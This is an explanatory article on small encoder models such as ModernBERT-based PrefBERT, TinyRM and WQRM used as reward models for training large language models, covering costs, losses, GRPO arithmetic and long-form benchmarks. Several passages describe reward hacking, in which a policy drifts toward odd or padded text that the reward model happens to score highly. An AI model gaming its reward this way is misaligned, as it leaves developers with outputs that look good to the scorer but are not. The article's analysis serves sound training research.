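# Small encoder classifiers as reward models for large language models

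## What is a small encoder reward model, and what does it replace?

A reward model scores text written by another model. Developers use one during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a large language model produces answers and learns to favor the kind that score well. Most reward models are large language models too, with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A small encoder reward model does the same job with roughly 100 to 600 million parameters. It belongs to the family of BERT, a 2018 network for classifying and searching text. It can read a text and output a score, but it cannot write text itself.

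Using encoders to reward text generators predates today's chatbots. *BERT as a Teacher* (2020) rewarded a generator using BERT's internal representations of words, as a finer signal than counting the word sequences its output shared with a reference answer. The approach remained marginal. In *Tiny Reward Models* (2025), Pan trains encoders of 150 and 400 million parameters and notes that the literature on reward models built from ordinary language models is extensive, while considerably less has been written about those built from encoders. Much of the evidence about reward models therefore comes from the larger language models, and we can only infer that it applies to encoders.

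### One training step

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the procedure in a form that is still recognisable. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers that people had written, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

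In each step of that last stage, the trainer draws a prompt, and the model being trained, called the policy, generates a complete answer. The reward model takes the prompt and answer and returns one number. An optimization algorithm (PPO in InstructGPT, often GRPO in newer work) then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The weakness is easy to see. The loop pushes up the score, and the score is only a stand-in for quality. A policy that drifts far enough from its starting point can reach strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, lists some symptoms of training gone off the rails: repeated text, sudden switches of language, a litter of special characters. The usual restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how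 far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model:

KL = average of [log p(answer) − log q(answer)], over answers sampled from the policy

Here p is the probability that the current policy gives to an answer, and q is the probability that the starting model gives to it. If the two models are identical, the KL divergence is zero. If the policy is now ten times as likely as the starting model to produce a certain answer, that answer contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The trainer multiplies this figure by a coefficient β and subtracts the result from the reward. With β at 0.05, the answer loses about 0.12 points, so the reward model must score it at least that much higher to justify the shift.

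Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still include this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert. Recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents often leave it out. In *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course, Lambert links the penalty's shrinking role to the source of the reward, since a program that verifies an answer is much harder to over-exploit than a learned reward model. An encoder is a learned reward model, so this argument doesn't justify dropping the penalty when using one.

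### Why long answers need a learned score

A program can check a mathematics answer by comparing it with the known one, and can check code by running tests. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a paper on training a model to write texts of thousands of words, calls such rule-based checks generally infeasible for open-ended writing, because writing quality is subjective and has many dimensions.

Code can check some properties of a long answer. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can verify the letter but not judge the quality of the poem. Length can also be checked, and *LongWriter-Zero* has a separate reward for it, alongside a writing reward model trained on manually labelled preferences.

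When a prompt already has a good reference answer, one can measure how closely a new answer resembles it. ROUGE counts overlapping words and phrases, and BERTScore compares vector representations of the two texts. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that both correlate poorly with human preferences on long outputs. This is unsurprising, since two good essays on the same question may share few sentences. The remaining option is preference, which means asking which of two answers is better. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use "when there is no right answer".

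### Encoder or decoder, discriminative or generative

People often run two separate choices together here. One concerns how the network reads and the other concerns what it puts out.

A decoder, the design behind GPT, Claude and Llama, processes text from left to right, and each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw only on the tokens before it. An encoder lets every token draw on the tokens on both sides. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Finally, a Replacement for BERT*, explain that a decoder must not use later tokens because it is meant to generate them, whereas an encoder is meant to compress existing text into a list of numbers. Developers can still make a decoder score text by replacing its word-predicting output with a small layer that produces one number. They read that number at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole answer. *Reward Models Are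 Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard recipe.

The second choice is between a discriminative reward model, which outputs a score or class directly, and a generative one, which writes its verdict as text. The second kind usually goes by the name of LLM judge. All four combinations exist:

| | Discriminative: returns a score | Generative: produces a verdict |
|---|---|---|
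| **Encoder** | PrefBERT, 150 million parameters (Li and colleagues) | TinyRM, 150 and 400 million, which fills in one masked word (Pan) |
| **Decoder** | Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 and 8 billion; Nemotron-340B-Reward | GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4, prompted to judge |

TinyRM doesn't fit neatly in its cell. Pan shows the encoder two candidate answers and a sentence naming the better one, with that answer's number blanked out, and the encoder predicts the missing number. The output is technically a verdict in words, but it is only one word long and includes no reasoning.

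This confusion can mislead readers when a paper says "classifier". Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long answers in *Long-form RewardBench* and concluded that classifiers generalise better than generative models trained on the same data. But every classifier in their table of top results is a decoder with a scoring layer and 3 to 70 billion parameters, so the finding is about the type of output and doesn't show how a 150-million-parameter encoder would do. "Discriminative" doesn't imply small either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the term for Nemotron-340B-Reward, which is more than two thousand times the size of the smaller encoders discussed here.

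### The alternatives and their prices

The most direct option is to have people rate the answers. Lambert estimates that serious preference data costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and gives a contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller example. That money buys a fixed dataset, not ratings for every new answer the model produces during training. *ACE-RL* (2025), a long-form training method, ran for 200 steps with a batch size of 64 and 32 answers per prompt, or about 410,000 answers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one human preference label on roughly 300 words of text costs $0.67. At that rate, rating the answers from a single run would cost about $274,000, even for texts much shorter than those *ACE-RL* was designed to produce, and the hardware would sit idle while people rated them.

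People also disagree, so the human judgement that reward models are meant to reproduce is noisy. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues hired after a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Decoder reward models trained on some of those labellers' choices predicted the others' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

A large scalar reward model, meaning a decoder with a scoring layer, replaces the human raters during training. Good ones are free to download. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a current open training recipe, uses an existing 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and collects no new human labels. But the trainer has to run a second network of several billion parameters on every answer, which adds computation. InstructGPT's developers had already paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion, partly to save compute and partly because training a reward model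 of the larger size could be unstable.

An LLM judge needs even more computation, since it has to generate text and sometimes reason at length first. But it is flexible, because the developer can change the criteria by rewriting the instructions, without retraining, and can read the judge's explanation. *ACE-RL* has an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model assess each answer against a checklist of requirements, with an average of between five and six per prompt. Li and colleagues identify the amount of computation as the main obstacle to using judges in GRPO, which generates several answers to every prompt and needs each one evaluated. Huang and colleagues found that judges frequently gave different answers the same score when rating them one at a time. The judges did considerably better when they could see the candidates together and pick one.

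### The labels still come from somewhere

A small encoder costs less to run than any of these because it learns from judgments already made by human annotators, a prompted LLM, or both. Pretraining alone doesn't teach an encoder to recognize a good essay, so it needs examples labeled with such judgments. PrefBERT was trained on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, drawn from two existing datasets.

LLM labels are much cheaper than human labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* put the cost of a GPT-4 preference label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying $0.083 per human label and about $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label, though for classifying short TikTok comments, which is much easier than comparing essays. However, Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter on synthetic data gives a rule of thumb that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, while AI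 feedback is low-noise and high-bias. Noise tends to average out over many examples, but a consistent preference for, say, longer answers does not, and an encoder trained on such labels will probably learn it.

The same division of labour is common outside reinforcement learning. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model annotate examples, trained a BERT-type model on the annotations, and ran that small model over 15 trillion tokens. Warner and colleagues put the cost of the filtering at $60,000, and the cost of running the same text through even a very cheap commercial LLM at more than $1 million at 2024 prices. One large difference is that a policy in training moves toward whatever the encoder scores highly, while web pages do not change in response to the filter. An error rate that is harmless in filtering may therefore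 not be harmless in reinforcement learning.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators mostly supply comparisons: answer A is better than answer B. The reward model has to supply a number for each answer alone. The Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of A winning depends on the gap. With a and b as the scores of the two answers,

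P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about a 73% chance that an annotator picks A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.31, and the update pushes the two scores further apart. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 1.31, and a much stronger update pulls the scores toward each other.

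Lambert stresses that only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%. A raw reward of 1.5 is therefore meaningless on its own, and Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. The loss also doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts, because both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt. This is a fairly small problem for GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

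The formula does not depend on the type of network, so encoders can use it as readily as decoders. PrefBERT, however, does not use it and instead learns directly from the 1-to-5 ratings.

### What ModernBERT changed

For years, encoders were impractical for judging long text because they could not take all of it as input. BERT and most of its successors accept at most 512 tokens, perhaps a page. The preferred answers in Huang and colleagues' benchmark average about 3,200 tokens, so an older encoder would have scored only about the first sixth of a typical answer.

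ModernBERT, which the companies Answer.AI and LightOn released with collaborators in December 2024, accepts up to 8,192 tokens. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions, of 149 and 395 million parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of web text, code and scientific writing. The model learns to fill in passages with 30% of their tokens hidden. To reduce the computation needed for long inputs, only every third layer relates each token to the entire text. The other layers relate it only to nearby tokens, within a sliding window of 128. Rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding word positions, made it easier to extend the input limit. The developers trained the model on 1.7 trillion tokens at a length of 1,024, then on 300 billion at 8,192.

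That is enough room for an average answer from the benchmark, and usually for a reference answer beside it, but not for the longest preferred answer, which runs to more than 36,000 tokens. Even when a text fits, the model may not judge it well. Warner and colleagues tested long inputs on document retrieval, the task of finding the text that matches a query. A model can do this well and still miss a contradiction between the first and fifth pages of an essay.

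## How is an encoder turned into a reward, and what does it cost?

ModernBERT turns each token of a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. To get a reward from it, a developer usually adds a small output layer, called a head, and trains the encoder and head together on labelled answers. Published designs differ in what text the encoder receives besides the answer, what the head computes, and where the labels come from. These choices limit what training can improve, because a policy can only learn from what affects the score.

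### Rating an answer against a reference

PrefBERT is the plainest design. Li and colleagues join the reference answer and the response into one string, with a start marker in front and a separator between them, and feed it to the 150-million-parameter ModernBERT. They pool the encoder's output into a single vector h, and the head computes

score = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The labels are ratings from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues rescale them to this range by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, so a 4 becomes 0.75. The loss is the average squared difference between the score and the rescaled rating.

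Suppose an answer has a rating of 4, which corresponds to a target score of 0.75. A score of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.15², or 0.0225, and a score of 0.35 gives a loss of 0.16, about seven times as much. An error of 0.01 gives a loss of only 0.0001. The loss therefore trains the encoder to score answers roughly correctly, but it does very little to train it to rank two answers of similar quality correctly, and GRPO depends on that ranking.

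The Bradley–Terry loss uses the ranking directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes Bradley–Terry and regression as the two usual ways to train a reward model. It notes a lack of evidence that either is better on matched data, because each needs labels in a different format. The paper uses large decoders, so the question is at least as open for encoders.

PrefBERT's input doesn't include the question, so an instruction to answer in three sentences can affect the score only if the reference happens to have three sentences. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) trained LERC, an older BERT encoder with nearly the same head, to grade answers to reading-comprehension questions. LERC's input includes the passage, the question, the reference and the candidate answer. In one example, the question is what feature two doors have. The reference is "soundproofed",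 and the candidate adds that the soundproofing keeps the accused from hearing what is behind each door. The human rating was 5 out of 5, but one needs the passage to confirm the addition. PrefBERT learns from ratings in this same dataset without the passage or the question, which the human raters used.

### Where PrefBERT's labels come from

The human ratings in PrefBERT's training data come from MOCHA, for which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk scored 40,000 answers by how closely each captured the same information as the reference. The workers agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement). However, Li and colleagues describe the answers as mid to long, when their average length ranges from only about four to nine words across six question sets. Ratings of such short answers can teach an encoder to judge whether a phrase is correct, but hardly anything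 about whether an essay is well organised.

The long answers come from a family of datasets made with GPT-4. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, then write 20,000 instructions to match. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one to deserve each score from 1 to 5, plus another top-scoring response as the reference. No human rated the resulting 100,000 training responses, because each score was set in the request for the response. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, then paired up the same responses, ten pairs per instruction, and used the existing scores to pick the winner of each pair. IntelligenceLab (2025) links to this second dataset, the Preference Collection, on a Hugging Face page about RewardBert, a ModernBERT scorer that appears to be the same model as PrefBERT.

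For long answers, PrefBERT is roughly a distilled LLM judge, except that each training label is the score GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote the answer, not a score given after reading it. If GPT-4 aimed for a 2 and produced something closer to a 3, the label is still 2. GPT-4 also wrote its weak answers badly on purpose, so they may not resemble the weak answers of a policy in training. Each score refers to one rubric, perhaps humour or cultural sensitivity, which PrefBERT's input omits. Kim and colleagues did try to keep length uniform across the five scores, which should have given the encoder less opportunity to learn that longer is better.

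It is unclear how much of the training set came from humans. MOCHA and the Preference Collection together hold about 240,000 examples, and 80% of that would be ten times the 19,000 that Li and colleagues report, so they must have sampled, but they don't say how much they took from each. IntelligenceLab also lists a third dataset, Pedants, and Liang, Li and colleagues refer to three datasets in an abstract on the same model, while the paper has two. Whatever the mix, most of what PrefBERT learned about long answers probably traces back to GPT-4.

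### Similarity as a reward

One can also do without labels. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to explain the answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, for which tutors had already written explanations. A pretrained embedding model, meaning a network that maps a whole text to one vector, processes each explanation separately. With g as the vector of the policy's explanation, t as the vector of the tutor's, and m as the average vector of a random sample of texts from the dataset,

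reward = 4 × [cos(g, t) − cos(g, m)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pappone and colleagues subtract the second term because the explanations in this dataset are all similar, so even a poor one has a high raw similarity to the tutor's text. An explanation with a cosine of 0.85 to the tutor's text and 0.70 to the average gets a reward of 4 × 0.15, or 0.60. A vaguer one, with cosines of 0.80 and 0.78, gets only 0.08, although its raw similarity to the tutor's text is nearly as high. The reward therefore favours whatever makes this particular explanation different from a generic one.

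Embedding similarity is a weak check on truth, since an explanation with one reversed claim may have an embedding very close to that of the correct version. The total reward therefore has three more parts, each worth one point: a final answer that matches the known one, correct formatting tags, and a reasoning section that isn't empty.

Pappone and colleagues describe their scorer as an encoder-only transformer with 600 million parameters, but the model they name, Alibaba's qwen3-0.6B, is a decoder. Alibaba's embedding model of the same size is built on the same decoder. Unless Pappone and colleagues changed how the network reads text, their results come from a small decoder and are only indirect evidence about encoders. The formula would work with any network that maps a text to a vector, including ModernBERT.

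### Choosing between two answers

In TinyRM, the encoder picks the better of two answers by filling in a masked number. This is the same kind of task as in pretraining, so TinyRM needs neither a reference nor a new head. Pan starts the prompt with a task statement, then gives the answers as "Choice 0" and "Choice 1", and ends with the sentence containing the masked number. The loss is the negative log probability that the encoder gives to the right number, as in Bradley–Terry training.

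Before settling on this format, Pan tried two others. One pooled the encoder's output and added a classification head, much as PrefBERT does. The other labelled every token according to whether it came from the preferred or the rejected answer. Pan calls both "suboptimal" and the masked format significantly better, but the main text gives no figures for the gap, and Pan leaves systematic ablations to future work. This is a reason to test PrefBERT's head against the masked format, but it doesn't establish which is better, especially since PrefBERT is given a reference answer and Pan's pooled models were not.

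Pan also limits how much of the encoder can change during training. Many runs freeze the lower layers to preserve general knowledge of language. Some use DoRA, which splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and adjusts the direction through a much smaller add-on matrix. DoRA did much better than full fine-tuning on reasoning comparisons.

The Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) can compare two texts or score one alone. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, started from 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers then edited. Each example gives an implicit preference, since the edited version should be better than the original, and each version has a quality score from 1 to 10. The 1,000 training examples yield 2,000 scored paragraphs and 2,000 comparisons, with each pair appearing in both orders.

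The encoder is ModernBERT-Large. To score a single paragraph, it pools all token vectors, for example by averaging them. A linear layer and a sigmoid scaled to the 1-to-10 range then convert the result into a score. The loss is squared error, as in PrefBERT. To compare two paragraphs, the encoder processes both in one input, pools each separately, and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, with cross-entropy as the loss. The comparison head has no parameters of its own.

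The comparison head uses cosine similarity, which is symmetric. Swapping two vectors leaves it unchanged, so it can't indicate which of two independently computed vectors belongs to the better text. The head can work only because the encoder processes the paragraphs together, with information about their positions. Training can then make the two vectors similar when, for example, the second paragraph is better, and dissimilar when the first is better.

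The regression version of WQRM scores a single text without comparing it to another, which makes it the easiest of these designs to use in a training run. But its input also leaves out the writing instruction, so as the only reward it would give a high score to an elegant paragraph on the wrong subject. Chakrabarty and colleagues use their reward models to pick the best of several revisions of a draft, where the subject is already largely fixed.

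### Scoring an answer piece by piece

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which parts are faulty. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained three separate encoders on answers to ambiguous factual questions in which workers had marked the faulty passages. All three are versions of Longformer-base, an encoder for long inputs that predates ModernBERT.

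The relevance encoder receives the question and the answer, with a separator token before each sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas, semicolons or full stops). A small classifier reads the encoder's output at each separator and predicts whether the sub-sentence that follows is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. The reward is +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it does. The factuality encoder works the same way on whole sentences, but its input also includes source passages it can check them against. Both train with an ordinary classification loss.

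The completeness encoder returns one score for the entire answer and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers. Wu and colleagues derived the pairs from corrected versions that the workers had also written, so nobody had to compare answers. In each pair, the answer that drew on more of the source sentences used in the corrected version counted as more complete.

During training, each reward is added at the last token of the segment it scores, multiplied by a weight: 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality, and 0.3 for completeness. A sentence without commas that passes both the relevance and factuality checks scores 0.8. If it is true but irrelevant, it still scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the weights slightly reward padding an answer with such sentences. A comma would split the sentence into two irrelevant segments, lowering its score to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The completeness score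 and the KL penalty change the balance, but anyone who adds up segment scores should do this arithmetic before starting a run.

The answers here were also short for long-form generation. The human-written ones averaged about 65 words, and the policy could generate at most 200 tokens.

### What GRPO does with the scores

GRPO turns each answer's score into an advantage, which measures it against the rest of the group:

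advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Li and colleagues sample four answers per prompt. Suppose PrefBERT scores them 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.40. Subtracting the average, 0.55, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.088, gives advantages of 0.80, 0.57, 0.34 and −1.71. The policy moves away from the bad answer and mildly toward the other three, which seems right.

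If the scores are instead 0.601, 0.600, 0.599 and 0.600, the standard deviation is about 0.0007 and the advantages are 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The top answer leads by only 0.001, yet it gets a larger advantage than the best answer in the previous group. PrefBERT's labels were whole rating points, which lie 0.25 apart after rescaling, so this lead is 1/250 of the smallest difference between labels in its training data. A synonym or a line break could easily account for it. When the policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation can turn scorer noise into a training signal as strong as one from a real difference in quality. A trainer can leave out the division or skip groups whose scores barely differ. The problem comes from the formula and applies equally to a large decoder's scores, though encoders trained on coarse ratings with a squared-error loss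 get little training in making small distinctions.

The formula also cancels any constant added to all the rewards in a group, and any positive factor that multiplies them all. The 4 in the embedding reward would therefore have no effect if that reward were used alone. But Pappone and colleagues add three other rewards, and the 4 sets the weight of similarity relative to them. A difference of 0.1 between the bracketed terms of two answers becomes 0.4 points, compared with 1 point for a correct final answer. The subtracted baseline doesn't cancel, because it differs from answer to answer.

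| Design | What it needs besides the answer | What it returns | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefBERT | Reference answer | Score from 0 to 1 | Crowdworkers; scores preset for GPT-4 |
| Embedding reward (Pappone and colleagues) | Reference explanation | Similarity, roughly 0 to 1 | None |
| TinyRM | Task statement and a rival answer | Choice between two | Public preference datasets |
| WQRM, regression | Nothing | Score from 1 to 10 | Quality scores for expert-edited text |
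| WQRM, pairwise | Rival paragraph | Choice between two | Expert edits |
| Longformer models (Wu and colleagues) | Question and source passages | +1 or −1 per segment, plus one overall score | Errors marked by workers |

TinyRM and the pairwise WQRM don't return a number for each answer, so GRPO can't use them directly. A trainer could compare every answer in the group with every other and use each one's average probability of winning as its reward. That takes 6 comparisons for four answers and 496 for 32, the group size in *ACE-RL*. Running each pair in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the answer that comes first, doubles the number. Comparing each answer with the same fixed answer, such as a reference answer or an earlier output of the policy, takes fewer comparisons, but if the fixed answer is much weaker or stronger than the group, nearly all the probabilities end up close to 1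 or 0. Both answers must also fit in the model's input. Two answers of 3,200 tokens each, the average for preferred answers in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, take up more than three quarters of ModernBERT's input.

The Longformer rewards have the opposite problem, since they contain more detail than GRPO in this form can use. Wu and colleagues trained with PPO, which can assign a reward to any token. GRPO with one advantage per answer requires the trainer to combine the segment scores into a total or an average, which loses the location of the error. Unlike a total, an average would at least remove the gain from adding more acceptable sentences.

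### The cost of a score

Running a transformer takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. This estimate is accurate enough to compare how much compute different scorers need. Suppose the policy has 7 billion parameters and writes an answer of 1,000 tokens. A scorer reads that answer along with a prompt or reference of 500 tokens. If the scorer is an LLM judge, it also writes 500 tokens of reasoning.

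| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Operations, in trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the answer | 7 billion | 1,000 | 14 |
| Small encoder scores it | 150 million | 1,500 | 0.45 |
| Larger encoder scores it | 400 million | 1,500 | 1.2 |
| Decoder with a scoring layer | 3 billion | 1,500 | 9 |
| Decoder with a scoring layer | 8 billion | 1,500 | 24 |
| LLM judge reasons and scores | 70 billion | 2,000 | 280 |

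The judge uses about 620 times as many operations as the small encoder. Scoring accounts for 95% of the operations needed to write and score an answer when the judge is used, and 3% when the small encoder is used. Switching from the judge to the small encoder reduces the total from 294 trillion operations to about 14.5 trillion, a factor of 20. Using the 400-million-parameter encoder instead of the small one raises that total by only 5%, so a developer has little reason to choose the smaller one if the larger one scores answers even slightly better.

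The factor of 20 somewhat overstates the encoder's saving, because it leaves out training the policy on each answer. By the usual estimate, a training update takes about three times as much computation as running the model over the same tokens, which adds 42 trillion operations with either scorer. The saving over the whole step is then closer to a factor of six. The 70-billion-parameter judge is also large, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in *ACE-RL* would need 32 trillion operations for the same 2,000 tokens.

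An encoder processes all the tokens of an answer at once, whereas a policy or a judge generates its tokens one after another, which uses the hardware less efficiently. Generating answers and writing out a judge's reasoning therefore take up even more of the time than the operation counts in the table suggest. The small encoder also needs less memory than a large judge. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 0.3 gigabytes and fits beside the policy on one graphics card, while a 70-billion-parameter judge takes up 140 gigabytes and needs several cards of its own.

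The few measurements are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues found that using three Longformer reward models instead of one added about 1% to training time, and that training each of the three took one or two hours on one or two A100 GPUs. Li and colleagues report that policies with 3 billion parameters took ten hours longer to train against a 3-billion-parameter decoder than against their other rewards. They attribute the delay to the longer answers that the decoder encouraged rather than to scoring time. If so, the length of the answers a reward model encourages can affect training time more than the model's size does.

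Comparing answers in pairs can use up much of the compute that a small encoder saves. With a task statement of 200 tokens and two answers of 1,000 tokens each, one comparison by the 400-million-parameter TinyRM takes about 1.8 trillion operations. Comparing all pairs in a group of 32 answers takes roughly 27 trillion operations per answer, nearly twice what the policy uses to write it.

For PrefBERT and the embedding reward, the larger expense may be the references, since every training prompt needs one. Wu and colleagues paid their workers $16.50 an hour and cite an estimate that writing one answer for their dataset takes 15 minutes. At that rate, a reference costs about $4, and references for the roughly 29,500 prompts on which Li and colleagues trained their policies would have cost about $120,000. That figure assumes answers much shorter than the references Li and colleagues used, which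 average 185 words. They avoided the expense by taking references from existing collections of posts from a Reddit forum, web documents, and output from an older OpenAI model. PrefBERT then scores the policy by how well it agrees with those texts, including any that are wrong.

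## How well do small classifiers judge long text, and does that predict training success?

A small encoder saves money only if its scores are good enough to train on. Researchers usually check a reward model by its static accuracy, which is how often it scores a better answer to a prompt above a worse one. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure this on long or literary text, and their results seem to conflict, with classifiers doing about as well as the best LLM judges on one and barely better than chance on the other. Neither benchmark includes a score for an encoder, so applying either result to models like ModernBERT is an inference.

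### Long answers with a clear winner

Huang and colleagues report that Long-form RewardBench has 1,816 items, although their counts for its five tasks add up to only about 1,580. The tasks are question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In each reasoning item, the reward model has to rank a correct solution above an incorrect one. In every other item, it has to score one good answer above all three others. Guessing would therefore succeed on half of the reasoning items and a quarter of the rest, or about 32% overall.

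| Model | Type | Overall | Questions | Retrieval | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion | Classifier | 74.9 | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge | 74.6 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 74.4 | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B reward model | Classifier | 74.4 | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
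| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge | 73.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 60.9 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 |

The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model leads GPT-4.1 by 0.3 points, or about five items, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead also depends on an odd result in question answering, where it scored 87.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.9, while no other listed model scored above 61.1. Huang and colleagues don't explain this. If the 3-billion-parameter model had scored 60 on that task, its overall score would be about four points lower. Good classifiers and the judges of 2025 therefore seem roughly level on this benchmark. Newer judges would probably do better.

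On reasoning, most classifiers scored around 70, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to chain-of-thought, because judges, unlike classifiers, can work through a solution before deciding. But Gemini is the only judge above 90, and GPT-4.1 did no better than the small Skywork model, so chain-of-thought evidently helps some judges much more than others. An encoder can't work through a solution either, and it has far fewer parameters than the other classifiers to compensate.

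Small judges are not an easy substitute either. Huang and colleagues tried three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters that were already fine-tuned for evaluation. When one of the 8-billion-parameter models had to pick the best of four answers, 69% of its outputs were invalid, a problem classifiers avoid because they always return a number.

Most of the benchmark's labels come from LLMs. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to confirm that the chosen answer was better than each of the other three. Only the reasoning labels, which cover fewer than 30% of the items, come from checking solutions. So outside reasoning, a high score means agreement with two LLMs, which may share preferences that human readers don't have.

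The good answers are longer on average in every task (2,779 tokens against 2,090 in writing), and many come from large commercial models, while the bad ones come mostly from smaller models. Even if longer answers often contain more useful information, as Huang and colleagues argue, a reward model could still score well here through the shortcut of recognising length and the style of a stronger model.

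### One error in a long text

A separate test by Huang and colleagues controls for these shortcuts. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then inserted false statements or harmful phrases into one copy of each answer, at a rate of one per 1,000 tokens, and similar but harmless text at the same places in another copy. The two copies are otherwise identical, so a classifier must detect the bad insertions to prefer the right copy. The full set has 7,200 pairs.

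Huang and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier. GPT-4o's accuracy generally fell as the answers got longer, and it was lower for errors in the middle than for errors near the beginning or end. Length affected the classifier's accuracy much less, but it caught errors near the end more often than earlier ones. They suggest that this comes from training data, in which two texts start with the same prompt and differ only in the answers that follow.

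Another possible cause is that a decoder's scoring layer reads only the last token. If so, an encoder that averages its token vectors might not favour the end, but it might miss short errors. A false statement of 40 tokens makes up only 0.5% of an 8,000-token answer, so its own vectors would hardly move the average, and the encoder's attention layers would have to carry the signal to other tokens. Nobody appears to have run this test on an encoder, though it would take few resources.

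A related experiment is more encouraging for anyone with only short training examples. Huang and colleagues built 30,000 preference pairs, split them into four groups by length, and trained classifiers and generative reward models on each group. The classifiers, which were again decoders, did about equally well on long answers whichever group they had trained on, while the generative models did better after training on longer text.

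### Writing without the easy cues

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure taste alone. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, including fiction, poetry and advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt, and trained human annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The dataset includes only pairs where at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

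Four decoder classifiers with 7 to 27 billion parameters averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Fourteen LLMs prompted to choose between the two texts averaged 53.9%. One generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8% in English.

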